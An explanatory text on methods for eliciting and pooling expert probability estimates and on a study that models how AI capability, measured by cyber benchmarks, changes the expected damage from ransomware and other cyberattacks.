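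Experts can also give ranges or qualitative statements instead of exact probabilities. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, accept statements such as "between 10 and 30 percent" or "A makes B more likely" and turn each into an equation or inequality that the network's probabilities must satisfy. If no set of probabilities satisfies them all, the expert's statements contradict each other. Otherwise, the method treats every set that satisfies them as equally likely and calculates a distribution for each probability in the table.

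Their example is a network of four yes-or-no variables about HIV infection. The statement that sharing needles makes infection more likely becomes four inequalities, one for each combination of the other two causes. The network has only 16 possible combinations of values, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so the calculation becomes difficult for large networks.

For cyber risk, the language model's estimates sometimes fell as AI became more capable. Inequalities could prevent this, but they would also rule out falls that experts had good reasons for. Treating all the possibilities that satisfy the inequalities as equally likely can also create an uplift that nobody estimated. Suppose an expert says only that an attack succeeds between 10 and 30 percent of the time with either weak or strong AI, and that it succeeds at least as often with strong AI. The average success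 rates are then 16.7 percent for weak AI and 23.3 percent for strong AI, so the risk seems to rise by 40 percent even though the expert never said that strong AI helps.

Better software can save some effort without changing the questions experts are asked. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (Wang and Druzdzel, 2000) mentions a network for liver disorders that needed more than 3,700 numbers. Tables of that size don't fit on a screen, and users get lost while scrolling. Wang and Druzdzel built tables and tree diagrams that users can collapse to see only the rows they are working on. Their software also lets an expert fill in several rows at once when the answers are the same, for instance when a defence makes no difference against a certain kind of attack.

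## Combining the experts' answers

Before the simulation can use the nine ransomware experts' estimates, Murray and colleagues have to turn each estimate into a distribution and then combine the distributions across experts. Both steps affect the estimated risk, sometimes by a large factor.

### From a best guess and a range to a distribution

For probabilities, the team uses the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Its height at $x$ is proportional to

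$$x^{\alpha - 1}(1 - x)^{\beta - 1}$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine where the peak lies and how narrow it is. A computer searches for the pair that best matches the expert's best guess, range and confidence. The match is often imperfect, because two parameters can't satisfy every combination of answers. For example, a beta distribution that peaks at 50 percent is always symmetric, so it can't exactly match the team's baseline for execution, which was 50 percent with a range from 20 to 90 percent.

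Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit, so the team uses the PERT distribution for them. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lower bound $a$ to an upper bound $b$, with its peak at the most likely value $m$ and

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

The baseline number of ransomware groups was most likely 10, with a low value of 1 and a high value of 40. Using these as the peak and bounds of a distribution gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5. The mean is above the best guess because the range extends further above it than below. Estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are often lopsided like this, so multiplying best guesses can understate the risk. For attempts per group, a best guess of 200 and a range of 75 to 500 give a mean of 229. Multiplying the two means gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the best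 guesses.

In the study, 1 and 40 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team saw a 5 percent chance of a number below 1 and the same chance of one above 40. The upper bound must therefore be higher than 40. If the lower bound is zero, the upper bound is about 70 and the mean rises to about 18.

The same problem affects small probabilities. A beta distribution with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 20$ peaks at 5 percent but has a mean of 9 percent. For steps that nearly always succeed, the best guess overstates the mean. If nine steps each have a best guess of 95 percent and a mean of 91 percent, multiplying the best guesses gives 63 percent, while multiplying the means gives 42 percent.

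### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The simplest way to combine several experts is to average their distributions, which statisticians call linear pooling:

$$P(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x)$$

Here $P_i$ is expert $i$'s distribution and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, each of nine experts counts for one ninth. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric average instead and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

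$$P(x) \propto \prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The two rules can give very different results. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent and another gives it 50 percent, the linear pool is 25 percent. The logarithmic pool is about 3 percent (*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, 2022). The logarithmic rule can be understood as averaging the evidence behind the forecasts, and an expert needs a lot of evidence to justify 0.1 percent.

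*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts, citing work by Satopää and colleagues from 2014. But logarithmic pooling is a poor choice for the study's quantities. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) points out that if one expert gives a value zero probability, the pool does too. If one expert thinks there are 1 to 40 groups and another thinks there are 50 to 200, every value gets zero probability. If their ranges overlap slightly, the pool puts all its probability on the overlap, which both experts considered unlikely.

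The logarithmic pool can also give an outcome a different probability when the analyst splits that outcome in two. Suppose one expert gives no damage, small damage and large damage probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and another gives them 75, 5 and 20 percent. The logarithmic pool is 75, 15 and 10 percent, which puts the chance of any damage at 25 percent. If the analyst had asked only whether there would be damage, the experts would have answered 40 and 25 percent, and the pool would be 32 percent. Linear pooling gives 32.5 percent either way.

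*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a different weakness of linear pooling. Pooling the experts' answers before updating on new data gives a different result from pooling them after, whereas logarithmic pooling gives the same result in either order. Genest proved in 1984 that any rule that avoids both weaknesses must either sometimes overrule a unanimous panel or always follow one expert.

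Whichever rule they choose, analysts should pool the experts' distributions, not the ends of their ranges. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of two experts whose 90 percent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong.

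Averaging best guesses is also risky. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533 and the true number was 200, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) explains that a few experts are often wrong by enormous factors. Adding experts can therefore make an average of best guesses worse, although it helps when the analyst pools their distributions.

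### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst instead asks the experts test questions whose answers the analyst knows, and weights each expert by how well they do.

For each test question, the experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If $p_k$ are these expected shares and $s_k$ are the actual shares over $N$ questions, the expert's calibration score is

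$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten questions. One expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values, and the score is 0.68. An overconfident expert's intervals contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half of the true values lie outside the 90 percent ranges, and the score is 0.014.

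An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

$$I = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_{jk}}$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the share of a common background range that the expert's interval $k$ covers on question $j$. The expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the test questions. Even without a cutoff, the calibrated expert in the example would get 24 times as much weight as the overconfident expert if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high.

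Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated the weights from about 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the pools on the rest, using Cooke's own measure, $C \times I$. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, since the average calibration score was somewhat lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

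The advantage of performance weighting looks smaller if an analyst only wants one number. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool. Most of the improvement over simple averaging therefore came from pooling the experts' distributions, which requires no test questions.

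Other researchers have found less benefit from Cooke's weights. Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Clemen in which these weights gave narrower but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, and a 2009 study by Lin and Cheng that found little difference. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that 75 percent of 453 experts in published studies scored below 0.05 on calibration, and that the method typically gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts, weights with a cutoff did little or no better on new questions than equal weights. Without the cutoff, they reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent.

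### Test questions about future AI

The SaferAI team could have added such weights to its procedure. Hemming and co-authors show how to combine these weights with the IDEA protocol's four-number questions, but suitable test questions are hard to find.

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. The nine-scenario study's main questions don't qualify, because the success rate of real attacks may remain unknown even after the AI in question exists.

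An analyst could instead ask about related matters, such as past ransomware payments or the best Cybench score six months from now. But an expert on the history of ransomware may be poor at judging new AI, and one who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about criminals.

Questions about AI progress also tend to share a cause, but the calibration score assumes that they are independent. If AI improves faster than everybody expected, the true answers to twenty questions about benchmarks will all be high, and even a well-calibrated expert will score badly. In the worst case that Calleo simulated, 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5 percent should have. Adding more questions of the same kind has a limited benefit, because if the correlation between any two is at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent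 ones.

Even independent questions reveal little about an individual expert unless there are very many of them. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Language models can answer that many questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a panel of different models combined using Cooke's weights answered 85.9 percent of exam questions correctly when the weights were based on five test questions per subject, and 87.4 percent when they were based on fifty. But the models' training data may include the answers to published questions. The weights would also differ little among the five personas in the nine-scenario study, because they all come from one model.

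### Agreement through discussion

A panel can also agree on a distribution through discussion instead of a formula. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts first give their own estimates, and a facilitator shows them the resulting distributions. The experts then discuss the differences and try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all their arguments.

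Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's method and equal weights while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on questions about future AI, because it was a single exercise and the experts could draw on patients they had seen.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that how closely experts agree does not predict how well their panel performs, so agreement alone is not a sign of accuracy.

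### Why the order of pooling matters

An attack has two successive steps. One expert gives each step a probability of 0.2, given success so far, and another gives each step 0.8. The analyst can calculate the whole attack's probability for each expert and then average:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8}{2} = 0.34$$

Or the analyst can average the experts at each step and then multiply:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8}{2} \times \frac{0.2 + 0.8}{2} = 0.25$$

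If the analyst doesn't know which expert is right, 0.34 is the better answer. Averaging each step first loses the connection between the steps, as it did with skilled and unskilled attackers. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps.

| Steps | Multiply, then average | Average, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.067 | 0.002 |

Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step before multiplying them can also make the whole attack seem too likely. Suppose one expert thinks only the first step is hard and gives the two steps success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the other thinks only the second is hard and gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both experts' figures imply a 0.16 chance that the whole attack succeeds, but averaging first gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the attack.

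In each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal chances, and draw every factor (the number of attackers, the success probabilities and the damage) from that expert's distributions. An expert who expects AI to help attackers a great deal may give high estimates for all of these. Mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's damage would break up such combinations and lose many of the highest results.

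The methodology paper is less clear about the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues describe taking a simple average of the five personas' estimates, but they also give the rule of sampling one expert at a time. If they averaged each factor before multiplying, they would lose the connections that the rule is meant to keep.

Sampling this way preserves connections between an expert's best guesses, but not between the expert's uncertainties. Suppose an expert thinks that both steps have a probability of 0.2 or both have 0.8, and can't decide which. The computer draws the two probabilities separately, so the result is 0.25 again. To avoid this, the team would have to ask each expert how their uncertainties about the steps are related.

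Keeping each expert's estimates together also gives outliers a lot of influence. If eight experts' answers each imply 100 million dollars of damage a year and the ninth's imply 10 billion, the average is 1.2 billion, and the ninth expert accounts for 93 percent of it. The human estimates for ransomware were skewed in this way, with a mean above the middle half of the results. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* proposes averaging the mean and the median in such cases, which would give 650 million dollars in this example. But this compromise is not the expected damage, so an analyst should not multiply or add it as if it were.

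### Independence that every expert accepts

In the two-step example, both experts think that the steps are independent, but in the pooled distribution they are dependent. Each step has a probability of 0.5, and the second step's probability rises to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 if the first succeeds. Success at the first step suggests that the expert who gave 0.8 is right, which makes success at the second more likely.

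Even when nine experts all accept the same network diagram, the average of their probabilities can need arrows that none of them would draw. This is a general feature of linear pooling, which *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) traces to work by Laddaga in 1977 and by Lehrer and Wagner in 1983.

Logarithmic pooling does better but can still fail. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that it preserves a simple chain such as AI capability → attack success → damage, but can fail when two independent causes affect the same outcome. Suppose two experts agree that strong AI and strong defences each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent. They also agree on how likely an attack is to succeed, except when both the AI and the defences are strong, where one says 0.1 and the other says 0.9. The logarithmic pool then lowers the probability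 of that combination from 0.25 to 0.17 because the experts disagree about what would happen in it. This makes strong defences less likely when attackers have strong AI, even though both experts consider the two independent.

Pennock and Wellman prove that no pooling rule that meets three mild conditions can always keep the structure the experts agreed on. The rule must accept a unanimous opinion, it must not always follow one expert, and the relative probability it gives two outcomes must depend only on what the experts said about those two.

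An analyst can keep the network's structure by averaging the experts' answers separately for each conditional probability table, but the result then depends on which way the arrows point. In one of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two experts' beliefs about two events imply an average probability of 0.36 that both happen. For the same beliefs, averaging the tables gives 0.30 with the arrow in one direction and 0.33 with it reversed.

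The better solution is to keep the experts' networks separate and average only their results. This is equivalent to adding a root node for "which expert is right", with arrows to all the factors. Every independence that the experts accept then holds once that node is known. Sampling one expert at a time has the same effect, so a missing arrow in the study's diagrams represents each expert's beliefs, not the pooled result. New evidence should change the probabilities of the root node, because it can favour one expert over another.

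### When the experts fall into two camps

Suppose four of nine experts think that an AI would double the damage from ransomware, and five think it would multiply the damage by 20. The average is 12, which none of them believes. The full pooled distribution has two peaks, but a published mean and range would not show them. The same wide range could come from nine experts who gave similar answers but were all very unsure.

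If all nine experts are unsure, further general research may help. If they are split into two camps, they may disagree about one particular question, such as whether the need for technical skill is what keeps people from becoming ransomware criminals, and a study of that question could settle more than another round of estimates. Williams and colleagues note that a panel with two competing hypotheses may prefer to produce two distributions. An analyst can run the network once with each distribution and publish both results with the reasons behind them.

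Reporting the camps' results separately also keeps the answer from depending on how many experts each camp has. With equal weights, the pooled chance that this AI multiplies damage at least tenfold is 5/9, or 56 percent. If two experts from the larger camp had declined and two from the smaller camp had replaced them, it would be 33 percent.

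## Calculating the change in risk

Murray and colleagues publish the full calculation for one of their nine baselines, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who break in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, copy the company's data and then lock its files. The table gives the team's estimates of how often attackers without AI succeed at each step.

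| Step | Most likely | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (locking the files) | 80% | 60–90% |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** | |

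The 6.4 percent is the product of the nine most likely values. The two preparatory tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, count as certain, so they don't change the product. Execution is the biggest obstacle. If the attackers' code always ran, 12.8 percent of attempts would succeed.

A successful attack costs the victim about 815,000 dollars. Recovery, including lost business, accounts for 650,000 of this. The other 165,000 is the average ransom, because the team assumes that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay 550,000 on average. The chance that a victim pays is therefore part of the damage, not of the 6.4 percent. The team rounds the damage to 0.8 million and multiplies:

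$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year}$$

### Where the baseline numbers come from

The team estimates the number of groups from a series of guesses, starting with the number of affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware they get from its developers. They assume that three large ransomware operations have 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones have 50 each, which makes 700 affiliates, although they put the number of operations at about 80. They then assume that about 200 of the affiliates are groups of ten, that 40 percent of these groups attack companies of this size, and that 40 percent of those both steal and lock data. About 29 percent of the remaining groups get in through a software flaw, which leaves nine or ten.

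In the industry reports behind these shares, estimates of how often ransomware attacks include data theft range from 30 to 96 percent. Using the lowest estimate would give 7 groups, and using the highest would give 22.

The estimate of 200 attempts per group is no more reliable. Two of the three estimates behind it assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed. These are 350, based on known successes, and 400, based on the payouts a group needs. With the table's 6.4 percent success rate, they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the 500 that the team uses as its 95th percentile.

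The 350 may also be far too high because most of the records behind it count victims per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. The team treats these counts as victims per person and multiplies them by ten. If the records describe groups, the 350 should be 35.

For the attack steps, the team mostly found statistics about defences instead of success rates. For example, they knew roughly how many companies have modern detection software, and they had a report that 58 percent of backups fail during data recovery. They used their judgement to turn such figures into probabilities. The ranges are widest for initial access, execution and privilege escalation.

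The recovery cost has the most direct support, a survey by the security company Sophos in which companies with 100 to 250 employees reported an average of 638,000 dollars. This may be too high, because the survey asked about each company's most significant attack. The ransom estimate is less certain. The team assumed that a reported average payment of 106,000 dollars was a median. To estimate the mean, they multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. If the 106,000 dollars was already a mean, the estimated damage per attack would fall by 16 percent.

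The number of groups and the attempts per group are therefore the weakest inputs, and an error in either directly affects the total.

Murray and colleagues check their result against criminals' incomes. With these figures, each group collects about 2.1 million dollars in ransoms a year, or 210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned that much, ransoms worldwide would total about 600 million dollars a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted 813 million in 2024. This gives some support to the figures for attempts, success rate and ransom taken together, but errors in them could cancel out. The check does not test the number of groups or the recovery cost, which makes up 80 percent of the damage.

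### The same calculation with AI

The calculation with AI starts at the two benchmark nodes. To represent the best AI of October 2025, the team used published scores to work out the hardest task that AI could solve on each benchmark.

Anthropic ran 37 Cybench tasks on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 percent of them, or about 20. The team assumed that these were the 20 that human teams had solved fastest. Of the ten tasks that the simulated experts considered, the hardest one among these 20 had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes.

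BountyBench was more difficult because AI systems don't solve its tasks in order. The best system with published results, a coding agent from OpenAI, had found five of the flaws. On the team's ranking from easiest to hardest, these were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and the ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This rule counts success at a few hard tasks as success at many easy ones, which may matter if the hard tasks require more dangerous skills. The system also had three tries at each task, which overstates its ability, while newer models had no published results.

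With both nodes fixed, the computer draws every factor from a single expert's estimates and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the published ransomware results), using one expert each time. The uplift is the average of these results divided by the average of the baseline simulation.

Dividing one average by the other is different from averaging the ratios. Suppose two baseline draws are 10 and 190 million dollars, and the two corresponding draws with AI are 40 and 200 million. The averages are 100 and 120 million, so the uplift is 1.2. Dividing each draw with AI by its baseline draw gives ratios of 4 and 1.05, which average about 2.5, mostly because one baseline draw happened to be small.

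Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values gives a rough result without running a simulation. The table below shows this calculation for the same ransomware scenario. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration stay at their baseline values because the team did not ask for new estimates of steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
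|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |
| **Uplift** | **1** | **2.4** | **5.3** |

The baseline here is 104 million instead of 102 million because the damage is not rounded. The uplifts are only illustrative because Murray and colleagues compare averages rather than most likely values.

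The study's baseline total of 102 million dollars is the product of the factors' most likely values. The same calculation with the AI of October 2025 gives 246 million. The simulation's most likely total with this AI is only 103 million, but this is the most likely value of the total itself, so its closeness to the baseline figure doesn't show that AI makes no difference. It is much lower than 246 million because most draws include a low value for at least one factor, while a few draws with high values for every factor give very large totals. Ninety percent of the draws with this AI fall between 9 million and 1.75 billion dollars.

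Dividing by the baseline removes some of its errors. If AI increases the number of groups by a fifth, the uplift is 1.2 whether there are 10 groups or 30. This works only if the experts estimate AI's effect as a proportion. If an expert instead expects AI to attract two new groups, the uplift is 1.2 with a baseline of 10 groups but 1.07 with 30. The error bars in the study's charts of total uplift don't include uncertainty about the baseline, because they show the spread of the results with AI relative to a fixed baseline average.

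### Success, volume and targets

A company that faces better attacks needs different defences from one that faces more of them, so the team separates these effects. *Efficacy uplift* is the change in the expected probability that an attack succeeds:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{P(\text{success with AI})}{P(\text{success at baseline})}$$

*Volume uplift* is the change in the number of attacks:

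$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker, with AI}}{\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker, at baseline}}$$

In the ransomware table, the best AI of October 2025 gives an efficacy uplift of 1.6 and a volume uplift of 1.3. Multiplying these by the increase in damage, 1.12, gives the total of 2.4.

*Target uplift* means that attackers who used to pick small victims can now attack larger and better defended ones. It has no formula. The team looks for it in the paired ransomware and sabotage scenarios by checking whether AI leads to more attackers or more successful attacks against the large targets.

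For ransomware, they found no clear sign of it. The number of groups attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed, and successful attacks followed the same pattern. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large sites than for small ones, especially with AI that solves every benchmark task, but successful attacks rose less for large sites. More attackers may therefore try harder targets without many succeeding.

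A ratio can't express the change in the number of attacks if nobody attempts them today. If amateurs never attack uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and even one attempt a year with AI would be an infinite uplift. The experts would then have to estimate the number of attacks directly, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a different problem from estimating a change.

### Dividing the uplift among the factors

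Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2, leaves the attempts per attacker unchanged, and multiplies the probability of success by 1.5 and the damage by 1.1. The total uplift is

$$1.2 \times 1.0 \times 1.5 \times 1.1 = 1.98$$

The dollar increase in risk attributed to the extra attackers depends on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. If the baseline risk is 100 million dollars, changing the number of attackers first adds 20 million. Changing it after the probability of success adds 30 million, because the risk has already risen to 150 million.

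The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the risk, which makes the calculation very simple. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor contributes the same amount in every order:

$$\phi_j = \ln \frac{\text{mean of factor } j \text{ with AI}}{\text{mean of factor } j \text{ at baseline}}$$

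The team then divides each contribution by the sum of all the contributions, ignoring minus signs in the sum:

$$\text{share}_j = 100\% \times \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

| Factor | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.2 | 0.182 | 27% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 59% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 14% |
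| **Total** | **1.98** | **0.683** | **100%** |

A factor's share differs from the percentage of the increase that would be removed by keeping that factor at its baseline. The probability of success has a share of 59 percent, but if better defences kept it at its baseline, the total uplift would be 1.32 instead of 1.98, which removes 67 percent of the increase. The number of attackers has a share of 27 percent, but keeping it at its baseline would remove 34 percent. An official deciding where to spend money should therefore rerun the model with each factor in turn held at its baseline, instead of relying on the shares.

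The shares also don't show the size of the uplift. If AI raised the number of attackers by 1 percent and changed nothing else, that factor would get a share of 100 percent. When a factor falls, its share is negative. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8, for example, the shares are 64 and −36 percent, so a factor can have a large share even when the total barely changes.

A smaller problem is that the shares are calculated from the product of the factors' averages, while the reported uplift is calculated from the average of their products. The two differ when experts who give high estimates for one factor also tend to give high estimates for another.

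### Results for the nine scenarios

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that solves every task on both benchmarks raises the estimates further. Murray and colleagues present the figures as illustrations of what such models can produce, not as forecasts, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Eight of the scenarios rely on simulated experts. In the ninth, the simulated experts' estimates implied a much smaller uplift than the human panel's.

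The AI available in October 2025 gives the largest uplift to phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that existing models already help write personalized emails and collect information about their recipients, which are tasks where an amateur has a lot to gain. But the study found no general pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

In some scenarios, the estimated risk changes greatly only with the more capable AI. For the sabotage of large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts consistently judged that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that solved every benchmark task probably could. The estimated risk can therefore stay almost flat across several levels of AI capability and then jump when AI removes one obstacle.

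The factor that contributes most to the uplift varies by scenario. For data theft by small criminal groups, the AI of October 2025 increases the number of attacks but not their chance of success. This scenario and phishing have the largest uplifts in attack volume. The number of attempts per attacker is not the biggest contributor in any scenario. The simulated experts' reasons included the greater risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks, neither of which depends much on an AI's skill at hacking.

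Execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation are the attack steps that contribute most to the change in success. This is partly a result of the study's design. In the scenario for ransomware against small companies, the team asked for estimates that assume the attacker uses AI for only these five technical steps, not for the other four.

### Why risk seems to fall in two scenarios

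In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk is lower with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues think two causes combined to produce this result.

The first is what the simulated experts called friction. They argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the ransomware scenario, they applied this argument to the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, all four risk factors fell. Because the factors are multiplied together, a 10 percent drop in each would lower the total by 34 percent.

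The other cause is the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which can lower a factor's average even when its most likely value stays the same. These falls multiply too. If an expert keeps the most likely number of ransomware groups at 10 but gives a range from 7 to 13, the average falls by 26 percent, from 13.5 to 10. If the averages for the attempts and the damage fell by the same percentage, the total would fall by 59 percent without any change in a most likely value. AI would then have to multiply the probability of success by about 2.5 to bring the risk back to its baseline.

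This second effect comes from the method. Friction could be real, but it lowers the risk only because the study assumes that all attackers in a scenario make full use of AI. An intelligence service that found AI a hindrance could stop using it, and the risk would return to the baseline. The two decreases in risk are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

The narrow ranges probably affect other scenarios too. Some factors have negative shares in the scenarios for data theft, the sale of stolen access and denial-of-service attacks, and the team gives the same explanation. Increases in other factors generally outweighed these falls, so the total still rose, but probably by too little. An analyst could avoid the problem by asking experts for the ratio of each factor's value with AI to its baseline value, and a range for that ratio. Experts could then give a narrow range to express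 confidence about the effect of AI without changing the uncertainty of the baseline.

### Benchmark scores since October 2025

The October 2025 setting becomes outdated quickly as models improve. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55 percent by October. On BountyBench, the best result rose from 5 to 12.5 percent during 2025.

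The study's "state of the art" results describe an older generation of AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that until January 2026 the leading models were good at finding software flaws but weak at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. It says exploit development improved dramatically later in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

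This does not establish that a current model fits the "saturated" setting, which requires an AI to reliably solve the hardest chosen task on both benchmarks. Skill at developing exploits suggests progress towards that setting, but it is not a score on either benchmark.

For ransomware against small companies, the BountyBench score matters far more than the Cybench score. The team made the number of groups, the number of attempts and the first three technical steps depend on BountyBench, while lateral movement, impact and the damage depend on Cybench. Using the most likely values again, an AI that solved every Cybench task but stayed at the October 2025 level on BountyBench would raise the yearly total only from 246 to 263 million dollars. An AI with the opposite profile would raise it to 519 million. A perfect Cybench score alone would therefore be weak evidence that the risk had reached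 the saturated level of 555 million.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

None of the nine scenarios covers worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Halstead and Righetti, of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), study worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

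The main obstacle to building such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, gives the attacker a high degree of control and spreads without any action by the victim. In 2017, hackers leaked exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms used them within two months.

The survey compared two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed by default that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. Developing an exploit is much closer to a real attack than a benchmark score is, so the experts had less to infer. But the survey has estimates for only two levels of AI capability, while the nine-scenario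 study has estimates for several levels in between.

Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered each round of questions after reading an early version of the report. Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk using a model that splits it into attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm, and the resulting damage. They also asked respondents directly for the overall probability and damage, in case the model was wrong.

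| Measure | Estimated change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm, using the model | Up by roughly $1–10 billion |
| Probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, asked directly | About three times as high |
| Expected total damage from worms in 2026, asked directly | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

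In their summary, Halstead and Righetti describe the model as a simple decomposition and do not mention a Bayesian network. But fixing the level of AI and comparing the result with a baseline is basically the same as fixing a root node.

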